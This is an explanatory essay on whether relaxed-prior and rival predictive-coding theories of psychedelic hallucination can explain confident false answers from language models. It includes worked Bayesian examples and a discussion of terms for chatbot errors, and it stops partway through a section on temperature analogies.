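# Relaxed priors, psychedelics and hallucination in language models: how far the comparison holds

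## How brains and language models are said to predict

Some neuroscientists think psychedelic drugs such as LSD and psilocybin weaken the expectations the brain uses to interpret what it senses, making beliefs easier to change. Could the same theory explain why language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make things up?

The comparison is attractive because the relaxed-priors theory belongs to a family of theories in which the brain works by prediction, and a language model is a program that predicts text. People also use the word "hallucination" for both: a person on LSD may see patterns that are not there, and a chatbot may cite a book that nobody wrote. Whether the similarity goes beyond shared vocabulary depends on what prediction and confidence are in each case.

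### The arithmetic of belief

A *prior* is what a system expects before it takes account of the present evidence. Bayes' theorem is the rule for combining the two. Barros (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate*, writes it for perception as

$$P(H \mid D) \propto P(D \mid H)\,P(H)$$

Here $H$ is a guess about the world, for example that a chair is in the way, and $D$ is the sensory data. $H$ starts with the probability it had before the data, which then rises or falls depending on how probable $H$ made the data.

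When the prior and the evidence are both bell curves (Gaussian distributions), Bayes' theorem gives an estimate that is the average of their means, weighted by *precision*. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a narrower curve has higher precision.

Take a listener in a dark room who expects a voice to come from straight ahead, at 0 degrees, and whose prior has a precision of 4. The ears place the voice 10 degrees to the right, with a precision of 1. The difference of 10 degrees is the *prediction error*. The belief moves by a fraction of that error, and the fraction is the evidence's share of the total precision:

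$$\text{new belief} = 0 + \frac{1}{4+1} \times 10 = 2$$

The precisions add, so the new belief has a precision of 5, and the listener is fairly sure that the voice is almost straight ahead. If the precision of the prior drops to 1 and the evidence stays the same, the fraction rises to one half, the belief moves to 5, and the total precision falls to 2.

| Case | Prior precision | Evidence precision | New belief | Its precision | Its standard deviation |
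|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prior | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0.45 |
| Weakened prior | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Sharper evidence | 4 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 0.35 |

A weaker prior makes a belief more responsive to evidence but also less certain. The loss of certainty is a reason for caution in comparing this effect with language models, because people complain that chatbots sound too certain.

In the bottom row of the table, sharper evidence moves the belief from 2 to 5, just as a weaker prior does, but leaves the listener surer than before. Someone who sees only the change in belief cannot tell whether the precision of the prior or of the evidence changed. Engineers call the fraction in the calculation the Kalman gain, after a method for tracking moving objects from noisy readings. Friston and Parr (2026) make the general point in *The phantastic organ* that the precision of the prior relative to that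 of the senses sets how fast beliefs change.

In this formula, the final precision does not depend on the size of the error, so a listener is equally sure after hearing a voice at 10 degrees or at a tenth of a degree. But a sensible listener would take a very large error as a sign that one of the precisions was wrong. Friston and Parr therefore suppose that the brain also estimates precisions, using the size of past errors.

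### Predictive coding

Predictive coding is the theory that the brain does something like this calculation at many levels at once. *Predictive Coding* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2022) describes a hierarchy of layers in which each layer predicts the activity of the layer below. Each layer compares the prediction with what it receives and passes up only the mismatch, called the prediction error, which corrects the next prediction. Low layers represent fine detail such as edges and patches of light, and high layers represent objects and scenes. The brain reduces error over fractions of a second by changing how its neurons fire, which is perception, and over longer periods by changing the connections between them, which is learning.

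The idea that the brain predicts what it perceives goes back to the nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, who thought of perception as unconscious inference. Its modern form draws heavily on a simulation that Rao and Ballard published in 1999. Some neurons in the visual cortex fire when a bar ends just outside the patch of the visual field they cover, and stay quiet when the bar continues. A cell that only detects features in its own patch should not be able to respond differently in these two cases, because it has no information about what lies beyond. In the simulated network, a higher layer predicted that the bar would continue, and the cell signalled an error when the bar stopped.

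Precision sets how much weight error signals get. Carhart-Harris and Friston (2019) propose in *REBUS and the Anarchic Brain* that psychedelics lower the precision of the priors at the top of the hierarchy.

Predictive coding is influential and contested, and the most damaging charge against it is that no experiment could refute it. The plain form of the theory is testable because it predicts a small brain response to an expected stimulus, which leaves little error, and a large response to a surprising one. Many recordings fit this prediction, but *Is predictive coding falsifiable?* (Bowman, Collins and colleagues, 2023) points out that others show the opposite. For instance, when a cue indicates where a target will appear, the early brain response is larger for targets that appear in the expected place.

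Defenders can reply that the cue drew attention to that place, which raised the precision of error signals from there, so a small error was given a large weight and produced a large response. They need a similar explanation for the well-known film in which a person in a gorilla suit walks through a basketball game and about half of the viewers, busy counting passes, fail to notice. The gorilla should produce a very large prediction error, so defenders must suppose that the brains of those who missed it gave almost no precision to signals from black things. If theorists can choose the precision after seeing the result, the theory can fit any result. Samara (2026), in *Predict this*, calls these "elastic appeals to precision" and gives an example from research on anxiety. An anxious person's beliefs about a racing heart may fail to update because the prior is too precise, or because the signals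 from the body are too imprecise. A difference between anxious and calm people on a heartbeat task would fit both explanations.

Bowman and colleagues have a good reply, based on a simulation of a small circuit. Raising precision made the circuit's response larger, earlier and higher in frequency. If extra neurons merely join in, the response grows but its timing stays the same. A larger response that arrives no sooner is therefore evidence against explaining the increase by precision. In the cueing data, most of the enlarged responses seem to have grown without a change in timing, though one may show the effects of higher precision. Bowman and colleagues do not present this as a refutation, and their simulation is deliberately simple. They also varied only the precision of prediction errors, not of priors, so their test does not apply directly to the theory that psychedelics weaken priors.

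Friston and Parr answer critics of predictive coding by arguing that anything which persists as a distinct system can be described as minimising prediction error, so the question of evidence becomes how a given brain implements predictive coding. Critics will see this as a concession, but Friston and Parr also list specific predictions they consider confirmed, including that the pathways up and down the cortex start from separate groups of cells.

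Some of the theory's specific predictions appear to have failed. In *Hierarchical substrates of prediction in visual cortical spiking* (2024), researchers recorded from neurons in mice and monkeys that watched sequences of images. They made one kind of change in the sequence thoroughly familiar, and occasionally broke the familiar pattern. Responses to the familiar change dominated in more than half of all neurons, although the theory implies that prediction should have damped them. Only higher areas responded to the unexpected break, although the theory implies that errors should arise first in early and middle sensory areas and then pass upwards. The general principle may be too flexible to test, but the detailed claims about circuits are testable and have a mixed record.

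### How a language model produces text

In predictive coding, "prediction" mostly means working out what the senses should be registering now, given a guess about what is causing the input. Friston and Parr distinguish this from the everyday sense of forecasting what comes next. Language models predict in the everyday sense.

Software first cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the model represents each token as a long list of numbers. The model is a network of adjustable numbers called *weights*. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion of them.

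In the main phase of training, developers run an enormous amount of text through the network. At every position, the network assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then imposes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 67% gives a penalty of 0.4, and a probability of 9% gives a penalty of 2.4. The program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over the whole body of text. The penalty is the same whether the text is true or false, so facts get into the weights only so far as they help to predict words. The model's *stored knowledge* is what the weights retain from this training.

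When somebody uses the model, the weights normally stay fixed. What varies is the *context*, the text that the model has in front of it: the user's question, any documents supplied with it, the earlier turns of the conversation, and the part of the answer that the model has already produced. The network draws on the context by a mechanism known as attention, which Barros gives as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

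The network computes a query, a key and a value from each token. It compares a token's query ($Q$) with the keys ($K$) of the available tokens, divides the results by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key, to keep them in a manageable range, and converts them into weights that sum to one. Then it mixes the values ($V$) in those proportions. After "The capital of France is", much of the weight might fall on "capital" and "France". In a model that generates text, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it.

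After many layers of this the network produces a score $z_i$ for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax formula converts scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the *temperature*, a setting the operator chooses. It changes how evenly the probabilities are spread across the tokens but never changes the tokens' order. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Doubling the temperature flattens them to 51%, 31% and 19%, and halving it sharpens them to 87%, 12% and 2%.

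The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context, and repeats the process for the next token. During training the context was always real text, but in use it includes the network's own output. An early mistake therefore becomes part of the context for every later token, and Barros notes that mistakes can compound this way.

This training teaches a network to continue text, which is not the same as answering questions. Developers therefore add *post-training*, in which people's judgments of sample answers guide further changes to the weights. According to Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, developers want post-training to produce fluent language, correct facts and no harmful content. Post-training pushes the network's probabilities towards the answers that people preferred, so they are no longer a simple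 forecast of what text comes next. Pantsar and Fabry add that a factual mistake is usually not a bug, because the program runs as its designers intended but the patterns it has extracted are not good enough for the question.

### Three things called confidence

*Felt confidence* is a person's sense of being sure. Carhart-Harris and Friston link it to precision, which they describe statistically as inverse variance and in experience as commensurate with felt confidence. This link is a postulate and is open to doubt. Mangalam (2025), in *The myth of the Bayesian brain*, complains that theorists sometimes use "precision" to mean the responsiveness of neurons and sometimes to mean subjective confidence. A drug might well change how strongly neurons respond without changing how certain a person feels. Only measuring the two separately could settle whether they change together.

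*Word probability* is the number that the softmax formula gives to a token. It often differs from the model's degree of belief in a fact. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model may divide its probability between "Canberra" and "The", as the start of "The capital is Canberra". Neither probability is then very high, even though only the phrasing is in doubt. Conversely, the next word may be almost certain halfway through an invented book title, because the words so far leave little choice. Lowering the temperature also raises the probability of the leading word without adding anything to what the model has stored.

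*Expressed confidence* is the confidence conveyed by wording such as "certainly", "I think" or "I don't know". A language model generates these phrases as tokens like any others, and the confidence they express may not match the probabilities behind the rest of the sentence. For example, a model with no information about a minor poet's birth month might give each month a probability of one twelfth. If March is drawn, the reader sees only "She was born in March", not that the other eleven months were equally likely. Barros describes the general problem of models making confident-sounding statements when they are uncertain.

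Drug researchers can ask people how sure they feel, but nobody has a comparable measurement for a language model, and Pantsar and Fabry found no evidence that chatbots have perceptual experiences. Engineers can read a model's word probabilities, but these have no agreed counterpart in the brain. Expressed confidence is the only kind that anyone can observe directly in both people and models. Anyone who argues from the precision of a prior to the tone of a chatbot's sentence has to justify every step between them.

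### Hallucination or confabulation?

In psychology, a hallucination is a perception without a matching stimulus, such as hearing a voice when nobody has spoken. AI researchers borrowed the word for false or unfounded output. OpenAI used it in its technical report on GPT-4, acknowledging in a footnote that it might suggest a human mind, and newspapers followed. People mostly use the word because others do. Barros comes closest to giving a reason, arguing that the same word suits both cases because they have the same cause: a brain in dim light and a model short of facts are both predictive systems that fill gaps with plausible guesses.

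The case for "confabulation" starts from where the error occurs. In patients, confabulation is a false account given without intent to deceive and without knowing that it is false. Edwards, writing in the technology magazine Ars Technica in 2023, preferred the term because a chatbot, like a person with a gap in memory, fills the blank with something that sounds right. The psychologist Henriques argued similarly in Psychology Today in 2024, stressing that there is no intent to deceive. *Confabulating instead of hallucinating in ChatGPT and generative AI errors* (2023) contains what is probably the neatest argument, which is that a model that invents a reference has gone wrong in its reply, not in perceiving the user's prompt.

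Hicks and colleagues (2024) prefer "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk without regard for truth. Pantsar and Fabry reject all three words. They object that psychologists disagree about what "hallucination" covers, that hallucinating requires conscious experience, and that it happens in perception, whereas a chatbot's errors happen in producing language. The first objection is weak, since most useful words in psychology have disputed definitions. The third is much harder to answer, and it matters for any comparison with psychedelics because theories of hallucination are theories of how the senses and expectations combine.

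Their case against "confabulation" is less decisive. They argue that if the word means false memories of one's own past, it cannot apply to a system that has no personal past, and that people confabulate partly to make sense of their own lives. Both points hold for this narrow meaning, but Pantsar and Fabry also quote a broader definition, on which people confabulate when they make inaccurate or badly supported statements that they genuinely believe. A chatbot's invented reference is badly supported, but whether it also meets the belief condition depends on whether language models believe anything, which the choice of term cannot settle.

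A plainer name is *unsupported answer*, meaning a specific statement that a language model makes without support from its prompt or from reliable stored knowledge. The term doesn't imply anything about perception, memory or belief, and an unsupported answer can be true. For example, a model that guesses the poet was born in March will be right about one time in twelve, but a correct guess is still unsupported.

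## The relaxed-priors theory of psychedelics and its rivals

LSD and psilocybin act on many receptors in the brain, but one, the serotonin 2A receptor (5-HT2A), seems to be necessary for their characteristic effects. Psychedelics that bind to this receptor more strongly take effect at smaller doses in people and animals, and volunteers who first take a drug that blocks it feel much less. Carhart-Harris and Friston's theory, REBUS ("relaxed beliefs under psychedelics"), proposes a series of steps leading from the receptor to changes in belief. Most of their rivals accept the pharmacology but disagree about how the drugs affect the brain's expectations.

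### From the receptor to the belief

5-HT2A receptors are densest in the cortex, the brain's outer sheet, especially in regions far removed from the senses. Many of these regions belong to the default-mode network, which supports thinking about oneself, the past and other people's minds. Many of the cortical receptors sit on deep pyramidal neurons, large cells in the fifth of the cortex's six layers. Supporters of predictive coding think these cells hold the brain's expectations and send predictions down the hierarchy, while cells nearer the surface send prediction errors up.

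Psychedelics make the deep cells easier to excite. Carhart-Harris and Friston argue that this weakens the priors the cells carry, because the excited cells fire irregularly and out of step with one another, and react more to whatever reaches them, including errors from below. A prior that gives way so easily to errors has low precision. Some rival theorists think the added excitability strengthens the priors instead, as one might expect. Brain recordings partly fit the relaxed-priors account. Psychedelics reliably weaken the slow rhythms called alpha and beta waves, which appear when many neurons fire in sync, and some researchers link alpha waves to top-down expectations.

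The priors at the top of the hierarchy are general assumptions, for example that solid objects keep their shape or that one is a particular person with a particular character. Carhart-Harris and Friston think that low doses mainly affect vision and that higher doses also affect these assumptions. They attribute ego dissolution, the feeling that the boundary between oneself and the world has gone, to a loosening of the prior that one is a separate self.

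Their emphasis on the top of the hierarchy is open to question, because the primary visual cortex, near the bottom, also has a great many 5-HT2A receptors. They accept that the drugs probably act on middle levels too, but argue that a change at the top matters most. High-level priors constrain everything beneath them, and regularities in sensory input do less to hold abstract beliefs in place.

A high-level prior that has lost precision can no longer suppress the errors that contradict it, so more of them travel up and change beliefs. These signals come from inside the brain as well as from the eyes and ears, and Carhart-Harris and Friston give special weight to the limbic system, a group of regions involved in emotion and memory. Someone lying still with closed eyes can therefore receive a lot of "bottom-up" information without any new information about the outside world.

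### The flattened landscape

Carhart-Harris and Friston picture beliefs as valleys in a landscape, with the state of the brain as something that rolls downhill and tends to stay at the bottom. For a Gaussian prior, the height of the landscape at a point $x$ is the negative logarithm of its probability. Leaving out a constant, this is

$$E(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\pi\,(x-\mu)^2$$

where $\mu$ is the expected value and $\pi$ is the precision. Precision is therefore the steepness of the valley's sides. For the listener in the dark room who expects a voice from straight ahead, a prior precision of 4 puts a belief of 2 degrees at a height of 8. With a precision of 1, the height is only 2. This is what "flattening the energy landscape" means in the simplest case.

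To explain a lasting change, the landscape needs at least two valleys with a ridge between them. If the drug only made a single valley shallower, the belief would slide back once the drug wore off. In *SSC Journal Club*, a review of the theory on the blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander compares the mind to an ant looking for the lowest ground but stuck in a shallow valley. If the ridges shrink for a few hours, the ant can walk out and find a deeper valley. When the ridges return to their normal height, the ant stays in the new valley.

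Carhart-Harris and Friston compare the effect of a psychedelic to raising the temperature in *simulated annealing*, a method computers use to search for the best solution to a problem. The program usually moves downhill, toward better solutions, but it accepts an uphill step of height $\Delta E$ with probability $e^{-\Delta E/T}$, where $T$ is a number called the temperature. It accepts a step of height 3 about 5% of the time at a temperature of 1, and about 37% of the time at a temperature of 3. The temperature starts high, so that the program can leave poor solutions, and then falls slowly until the program settles on one.

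Alexander gives the example of a person who decided early in life "I am a failure" and later achieved a great deal. A very precise prior lets this person dismiss each success as a special case. If the prior relaxes, the successes can count as evidence, and the new belief may last after the drug wears off. Carhart-Harris and Friston make a much broader claim, tracing "most, if not all" mental illness to faults in precision, which would explain why one drug might treat many disorders. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander suspects that enthusiasm for this claim exceeds the evidence, and points out that Friston's own earlier models of depression and anxiety do not obviously fit it.

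The annealing comparison doesn't guarantee that the new belief will be truer. Simulated annealing works well only if the cooling is slow. A reader of Alexander's review pointed out that heating steel and then cooling it quickly locks in a disordered structure. The effects of psilocybin fade over about three to five hours, and nobody has worked out whether that counts as slow or fast in this comparison.

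Another, simpler worry is that reopening all of a sane adult's priors is likely to make some of them worse, since most were right to begin with. Alexander sees two ways this could leave people believing in ghosts or conspiracies after a psychedelic experience. Their priors may never regain full strength, which would leave them open to almost anything, because unlikely ideas would still seem about as probable as likely ones. Or they may have formed new priors in favour of the strange ideas, in which case they would be convinced of them.

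### What should happen to confidence

If precision is felt confidence, as Carhart-Harris and Friston propose, then relaxing a prior should by itself make people less sure, as it did with the listener in the dark room. Psychedelics do make some people anxious and uncertain, but they also make people certain. Carhart-Harris and Friston quote one patient who was "convinced in that moment I had figured it all out", and they list insight, paranoia and delusional thinking among the effects the theory should explain. To explain how a relaxed prior leads to conviction, they need a further assumption, and they suggest that uncertainty is so unpleasant that people accept any explanation that will end it.

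They propose that psychosis is a longer version of the same process, in which weak priors let through a stream of unexplained errors and a rigid delusion eventually forms to account for them. They give several reasons why a drug experience rarely ends this way. The user usually starts with stable priors, returns to them within hours, and expects and even welcomes strangeness. They also say there is no evidence that psychedelics give prediction errors too much weight. This last claim matters because giving new evidence more weight is the easiest way to make a loosened belief end in certainty.

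Measurements of brain activity cannot establish whether psychedelics make beliefs less confident. Researchers have found that brain signals become more varied, or higher in *entropy*, under psychedelics, and Carhart-Harris and Friston cite this as evidence for their theory. But they also distinguish the unpredictability of brain activity over time from the uncertainty of the beliefs it represents. A drop in precision from 4 to 1 adds exactly one bit of uncertainty to a Gaussian belief, but there is no similar rule for calculating how uncertain a belief is from how varied a brain recording is.

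### How a weaker prior could cause hallucinations

Carhart-Harris and Friston's main example of a hallucination is a wall that seems to breathe. The visual system is noisy, so its estimate of where an edge lies wobbles slightly. Normally the assumption that walls do not breathe has so much weight that nobody notices the wobble. When a psychedelic weakens that assumption, V5, an area of the visual cortex specialised for motion, interprets the wobble as movement.

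This explanation works best for small distortions. It explains less well why the wall seems to breathe, because random noise should look like a flicker. Slow, regular swelling is an organised pattern, so something in the brain must organise it. The obvious candidate is another prior, perhaps one in the visual cortex that favours smooth motion.

The strongest criticism comes from Safron, Juliani and colleagues (2025), who argue in *On the varieties of conscious experiences* that if psychedelics only weakened priors, perception would depend more on the senses and should become more accurate. The arithmetic supports them, since weakening the listener's prior moved the belief closer to the sensory evidence, whereas a hallucination is a move away from it.

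Defenders of the relaxed-priors account can answer that bottom-up signals include noise, emotion and memory, so relying on them more does not necessarily make perception more accurate. This answer is fair, and it suits closed-eye visions particularly well. But it also makes the theory harder to test, because almost any vision fits the theory if a remembered face can count as bottom-up evidence.

*Computational spirits* uses the relaxed-priors account to explain why people on psychedelics meet spirits and other beings, but concedes that relaxation alone cannot explain why the visions follow local beliefs so closely. One anthropologist who worked at a shamanic centre in the Peruvian Amazon concluded that social interactions there shaped what visitors saw and heard, as well as how they interpreted it afterwards. Visitors gradually learned to perceive an ambiguous sight or sound as an identifiable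 being, which looks like an effect of expectations.

Opposite theories can explain a rarer problem, hallucinogen-persisting perceptual disorder, in which people keep seeing objects sway or pulsate long after the drug has left the body. Carhart-Harris and Friston suggest that higher levels of the brain never fully regained their normal control over prediction errors. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander suggests instead that hours of watching objects pulsate taught the brain a new prior, that objects pulsate.

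### The strong-priors account

Researchers who study psychosis had already developed a theory in which expectations cause hallucinations. Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017) describe its best-known experiment in *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*. They repeatedly paired a visual pattern with a faint tone in background noise, until volunteers expected the tone when they saw the pattern. Then they presented the pattern with fainter tones, and often with no tone. On each trial the volunteers reported whether they had heard a tone and how sure they were.

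Volunteers in every group sometimes heard a tone that was not there. People who regularly heard voices did so more often and with more confidence, whether or not they had a psychotic illness. Some of the healthy voice-hearers described themselves as psychics. Powers and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to each person's answers and found that the voice-hearers gave their priors more weight relative to the sound. Brain scans showed that some areas that responded to real tones were also active during the imagined ones.

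For example, suppose the pattern has come with a tone on nine trials out of ten, so the odds of a tone are 9 to 1 before the listener hears anything. On this trial there is only noise, and what the listener hears is three times as probable without a tone as with one. The odds fall to 9 to 3, so the listener still puts the probability of a tone at 75%, even though none has played. A listener who began with even odds would put it at 25%.

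*Hallucinations and Strong Priors* (Corlett et al., 2019) extended the argument to hallucinations in general. The strong-priors account easily explains why the content of a hallucination follows what a person has learned, and why the experience is convincing. It is less clear that the account applies to psychedelics. People on LSD see lattices and spirals that nobody taught them to expect, so the strong priors would have to include ones built into the visual system. The conditioning experiment also involved no drug. Carhart-Harris and Friston find the account appealing for some kinds of psychosis but reject it for psychedelics and early psychosis, where they think high-level priors are weak.

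### Strengthened beliefs, and a mixture

Safron and colleagues propose that psychedelics can strengthen priors, an effect they call SEBUS, for "strengthened beliefs under psychedelics". They start from the same deep cells as the relaxed-priors account, but suggest that mild stimulation helps these cells fire together in larger groups, which make stronger predictions. Only heavier stimulation would disrupt this synchrony.

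They add a second mechanism. Cells in the upper layers of the cortex that inhibit their neighbours also carry 5-HT2A receptors, and exciting them might reduce the error signals that travel up. Those signals would then do less to correct a strengthened belief. Both changes would increase the weight of the prior relative to the evidence. If the listener's prior precision rose from 4 to 9 while the precision of the evidence from the ears stayed at 1, the belief would move only to 1 degree, and its precision would rise to 10.

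Safron and colleagues' evidence is mostly descriptive. People on psychedelics see faces and figures in random textures and find deep significance in ordinary events. They also often report unusually sharp and detailed vision. The researchers suggest that these people may be experiencing their own expectations "more vividly, but less accurately", rather than perceiving the world more closely through their senses. The researchers also argue that a drug that only relaxed beliefs would resemble an anaesthetic more than a source of insight.

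ALBUS, short for "altered beliefs under psychedelics", combines the theory that psychedelics relax beliefs with the opposing theory that they strengthen them. It predicts that low to moderate doses mostly strengthen beliefs, especially at the middle levels of the hierarchy that represent objects and scenes, and that higher doses strengthen some beliefs and relax others. For example, weakening a person's general assumptions about the world could free a middle-level expectation that those assumptions normally suppress. The person would then see something specific and vivid and be less able to dismiss it.

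Safron and colleagues explain false memories in much the same way. Stronger imagery would make an invented scene vivid, and relaxed higher-level beliefs would make it harder to check where the scene came from. They expect false memories to be especially likely when both happen together. Neither effect alone would explain why the error is both detailed and convincing.

Visual illusions could help test whether psychedelics relax or strengthen priors. Many illusions work because the brain applies a normally useful prior to a misleading picture. Safron and colleagues expect low doses to strengthen priors, making people more susceptible to illusions, and high doses to relax priors, making them less susceptible.

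The prediction is less firm than it sounds, because the mixed account also allows strengthening to cause relaxation and the reverse. It could therefore explain most results after the fact. The complaint about elastic uses of precision in predictive coding applies here too. Still, if low doses made people more vulnerable to illusions that depend on simple features such as edges, looser high-level beliefs would be an unlikely cause.

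Safron and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence on dose. In animal studies, researchers tend to raise the dose until the animal shows a characteristic head twitch, so these studies provide little evidence about smaller doses. They also concede that exciting the damping cells might release error signals instead of suppressing them, because those cells can inhibit one another.

### Predictions that break into details

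An earlier theory, set out in *Perception is in the Details* (Pink-Hashkes, van Rooij and Kwisthout, 2017), starts from the same receptors but proposes that psychedelics split broad predictions into many narrow ones, rather than changing the strength of a prior. In this theory, the deep cells represent a general category when they fire together and its separate subcategories when they fall out of step.

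Their example is a walk in a forest. Normally the walker might expect an animal with probability 0.4 and a plant with probability 0.6. On a psychedelic, "animal" might break up into birds (0.2), dogs (0.1), butterflies (0.09) and elves (0.01), while "plant" breaks up into trees (0.3), grass (0.2) and flowers (0.1). The paper prints 0.6 for grass, but its totals require 0.2. The uncertainty of a set of predictions, in bits, is

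$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

This gives 0.97 bits for the two broad predictions and 2.49 bits for the seven narrow ones. Pink-Hashkes and colleagues equate this increase with the higher entropy that researchers report in the brain under psychedelics.

The probability of an animal is still 0.4 after the split, so the walker is exactly as sure about that as before. All the extra 1.52 bits come from dividing the same expectations more finely. A person could therefore enter a "more entropic" state in this sense without losing confidence in any general belief.

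A narrow prediction usually accounts for less of the sensory input than a broad one. If the brain predicts a dog, anything in the scene that doesn't resemble a dog becomes an error. The brain then switches to another narrow prediction, which soon fails too, so objects seem to change from one thing into another. When the input is clear, a detailed prediction may fit it very well, and Pink-Hashkes and colleagues use this to explain why the novelist Aldous Huxley saw flowers so vividly during one of his drug experiences. When the input is noisy, the brain may settle on a prediction it would normally never choose, and the person hallucinates.

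This accounts for the instability of psychedelic vision better than the other theories do, and it explains why hallucinations might be worse in dim light. But hallucinations of improbable things are still hard to explain. If the prior is 0.01 for an elf and 0.3 for a tree, the elf becomes the more probable hypothesis only when the input is more than thirty times as probable given an elf as given a tree. Noise could occasionally produce such input, but noisy input usually doesn't favour any hypothesis strongly.

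Pink-Hashkes and colleagues also say that levels of the hierarchy unaffected by the drug may strengthen their predictions in response to the extra errors. If so, even this theory relies partly on strong priors to explain what people see. The theory also predicts stronger hallucinations when people sit still, because the motor cortex has fewer 5-HT2A receptors and movement gives the brain another way to reduce errors.

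### From loosened beliefs to false insights

None of these theories fully explains how a person whose beliefs have become looser can end up more certain of something new and false. *An Integrated Theory of False Insights and Beliefs Under Psychedelics* (McGovern et al., 2024) addresses this with a theory called FIBUS, which begins with relaxed priors and adds a process that restores confidence.

1. The drug loosens existing beliefs, as in the relaxed-priors account.
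2. Ideas that those beliefs would normally have ruled out come to mind and combine in new ways.
3. One of the ideas arrives with a sudden feeling of insight. Psychedelics make such "aha" moments more frequent and more intense, and the person takes the feeling as a sign that the idea is true.
4. The idea becomes an established belief and shapes how the person interprets later events.

The third step depends on research with people who had taken no drug. In ordinary life an "aha" feeling is a fairly good guide, because it tends to accompany ideas that fit what a person already knows. *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming* describes two experiments that used this tendency to produce false insights. Participants first saw words on a theme, then tried to solve anagrams that looked like a related word but had a different solution. They often had an "aha" moment about the wrong word. Neither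 the theme nor the similar spelling produced the effect alone. The false insights were also associated with false memories of having seen the wrong word earlier. However, they felt weaker than true insights, so the feeling was still somewhat useful as a guide.

A feeling of insight can also make an unrelated claim seem truer. Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022), in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, asked 3,000 people to judge statements such as "people's core qualities are fixed" while solving an anagram. Participants rated a statement as truer if they had an "aha" moment with the anagram, although solving it gave them no evidence for the statement. In a second experiment, with 1,564 people, this happened only when the statement and the insight came at the same time.

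The example of the voice shows what such a feeling would do to a belief. Suppose that the listener's prior has relaxed to a precision of 1 and that a feeling of insight makes the evidence seem four times as precise as it is. The belief then moves to

$$0 + \frac{4}{1+4}\times 10 = 8$$

and the total precision is $1+4=5$, the same as before the drug.

| Stage | Prior precision | Evidence precision | New belief | Its precision |
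|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drug | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Relaxed prior only | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Relaxed prior and false insight | 1 | 4 | 8 | 5 |

The listener's estimate has moved most of the way to what the ears picked up, and the listener is as confident as ever. That confidence is unjustified because the ears' real precision is still 1. The listener's typical error would be about 0.8 degrees, while a precision of 5 corresponds to about 0.45 degrees.

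The new belief is also hard to dislodge. It now serves as a prior of 8 degrees with a precision of 5. If the next voice comes from straight ahead and hearing has returned to its normal weight, the belief moves back only to 6.7 degrees. It would take five such voices to halve the belief to 4 degrees.

People's metaphysical beliefs, at least, do seem to firm up in this way. *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs* reports that people moved away from materialism after using psychedelics, and that some became more confident in panpsychism, the view that mind is present throughout nature. If the drug had only relaxed their priors, they should have become less sure of materialism without becoming surer of an alternative. But other influences, such as the people someone takes the drug with, can also produce this kind of confidence, so the finding does not show that false insights were the cause.

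The weakest part of FIBUS is its claim that psychedelics increase the weight of new ideas. Carhart-Harris and Friston deny that overweighted prediction errors are normal under psychedelics, and the anagram experiments show only that feelings of insight can mislead sober people about small matters. However, FIBUS makes the distinctive prediction that someone who has had a false insight on a psychedelic should be more confident than someone whose beliefs have merely loosened, and that the extra confidence should be in the idea that came with the "aha" moment.

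The theories differ most clearly in what they imply about confidence, although several of the papers say little about it directly. For example, Pink-Hashkes and colleagues make no explicit prediction about how sure people will feel, so the one in the table is inferred from the lower probability of each narrow prediction.

| Theory | Reliance on priors | Confidence | Content of hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
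| Relaxed priors (REBUS) | Falls, especially at high levels | Falls, unless a new belief forms to end the uncertainty | Noise, emotion and memories that priors normally suppress |
| Strong priors | Rises relative to the senses | Rises for whatever the person expected | What the person has learned to expect |
| Strengthened beliefs (SEBUS) | Rises, especially at middle levels | Rises, with more vivid experience | Familiar forms and meanings imposed on unclear input |
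| Altered beliefs (ALBUS) | Rises at low doses; rises at some levels and falls at others at high doses | Depends on the dose and the belief | Vivid objects and scenes that the person is less able to dismiss |
| Over-detailed predictions | Broad priors split; unaffected levels may rely on theirs more | Falls for each specific prediction, but need not fall for general beliefs | Specific things that keep changing, especially when the input is noisy |
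| False insights (FIBUS) | Falls at first, then the new belief becomes a strong prior | Falls, then rises with the feeling of insight | Mainly concerns false beliefs, which follow from ideas that come to mind with an "aha" feeling |

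## What a relaxed prior would be in a language model

Applying the relaxed-priors account to a chatbot requires identifying what in the chatbot corresponds to the precision of a prior. Detailed applications of the theory to unsupported answers are hard to find, but there are related comparisons. *Automatic Minds* (2025), for example, compares language models with people under hypnosis. The two closest comparisons are in an essay and a paper by Barros. The essay uses language models to explain minds, and likens psychedelics to a raised temperature. Barros discusses hallucination in people and machines, and attributes it to priors that are too strong.

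### Two published comparisons

Mahon's essay *Psychedelics and Language Model Temperature*, in Interalia Magazine, starts with the softmax formula and an imaginary choice among nine words. At a temperature of 0.1, the model picks the most likely word about 90% of the time. At 0.5, it picks that word only 25% of the time, and words that had almost no chance begin to appear.

Mahon thinks psychedelics do much the same to the mind. Someone in bed who hears a noise at the window normally settles on one cause, perhaps a bird. At a higher temperature, a branch or a thrown stone would also seem plausible. Mahon compares psychedelic visuals to the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations although its lines don't move. Decisions change as well, because people notice options they normally overlook out of habit.

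The comparison fits the fact that psychedelics do not push everyone towards the same ideas, since a higher temperature favours no particular alternative. But it is a poor starting point for explaining a chatbot's confident mistakes, because in the essay low temperature makes people confident and high temperature makes them hesitate among possibilities.

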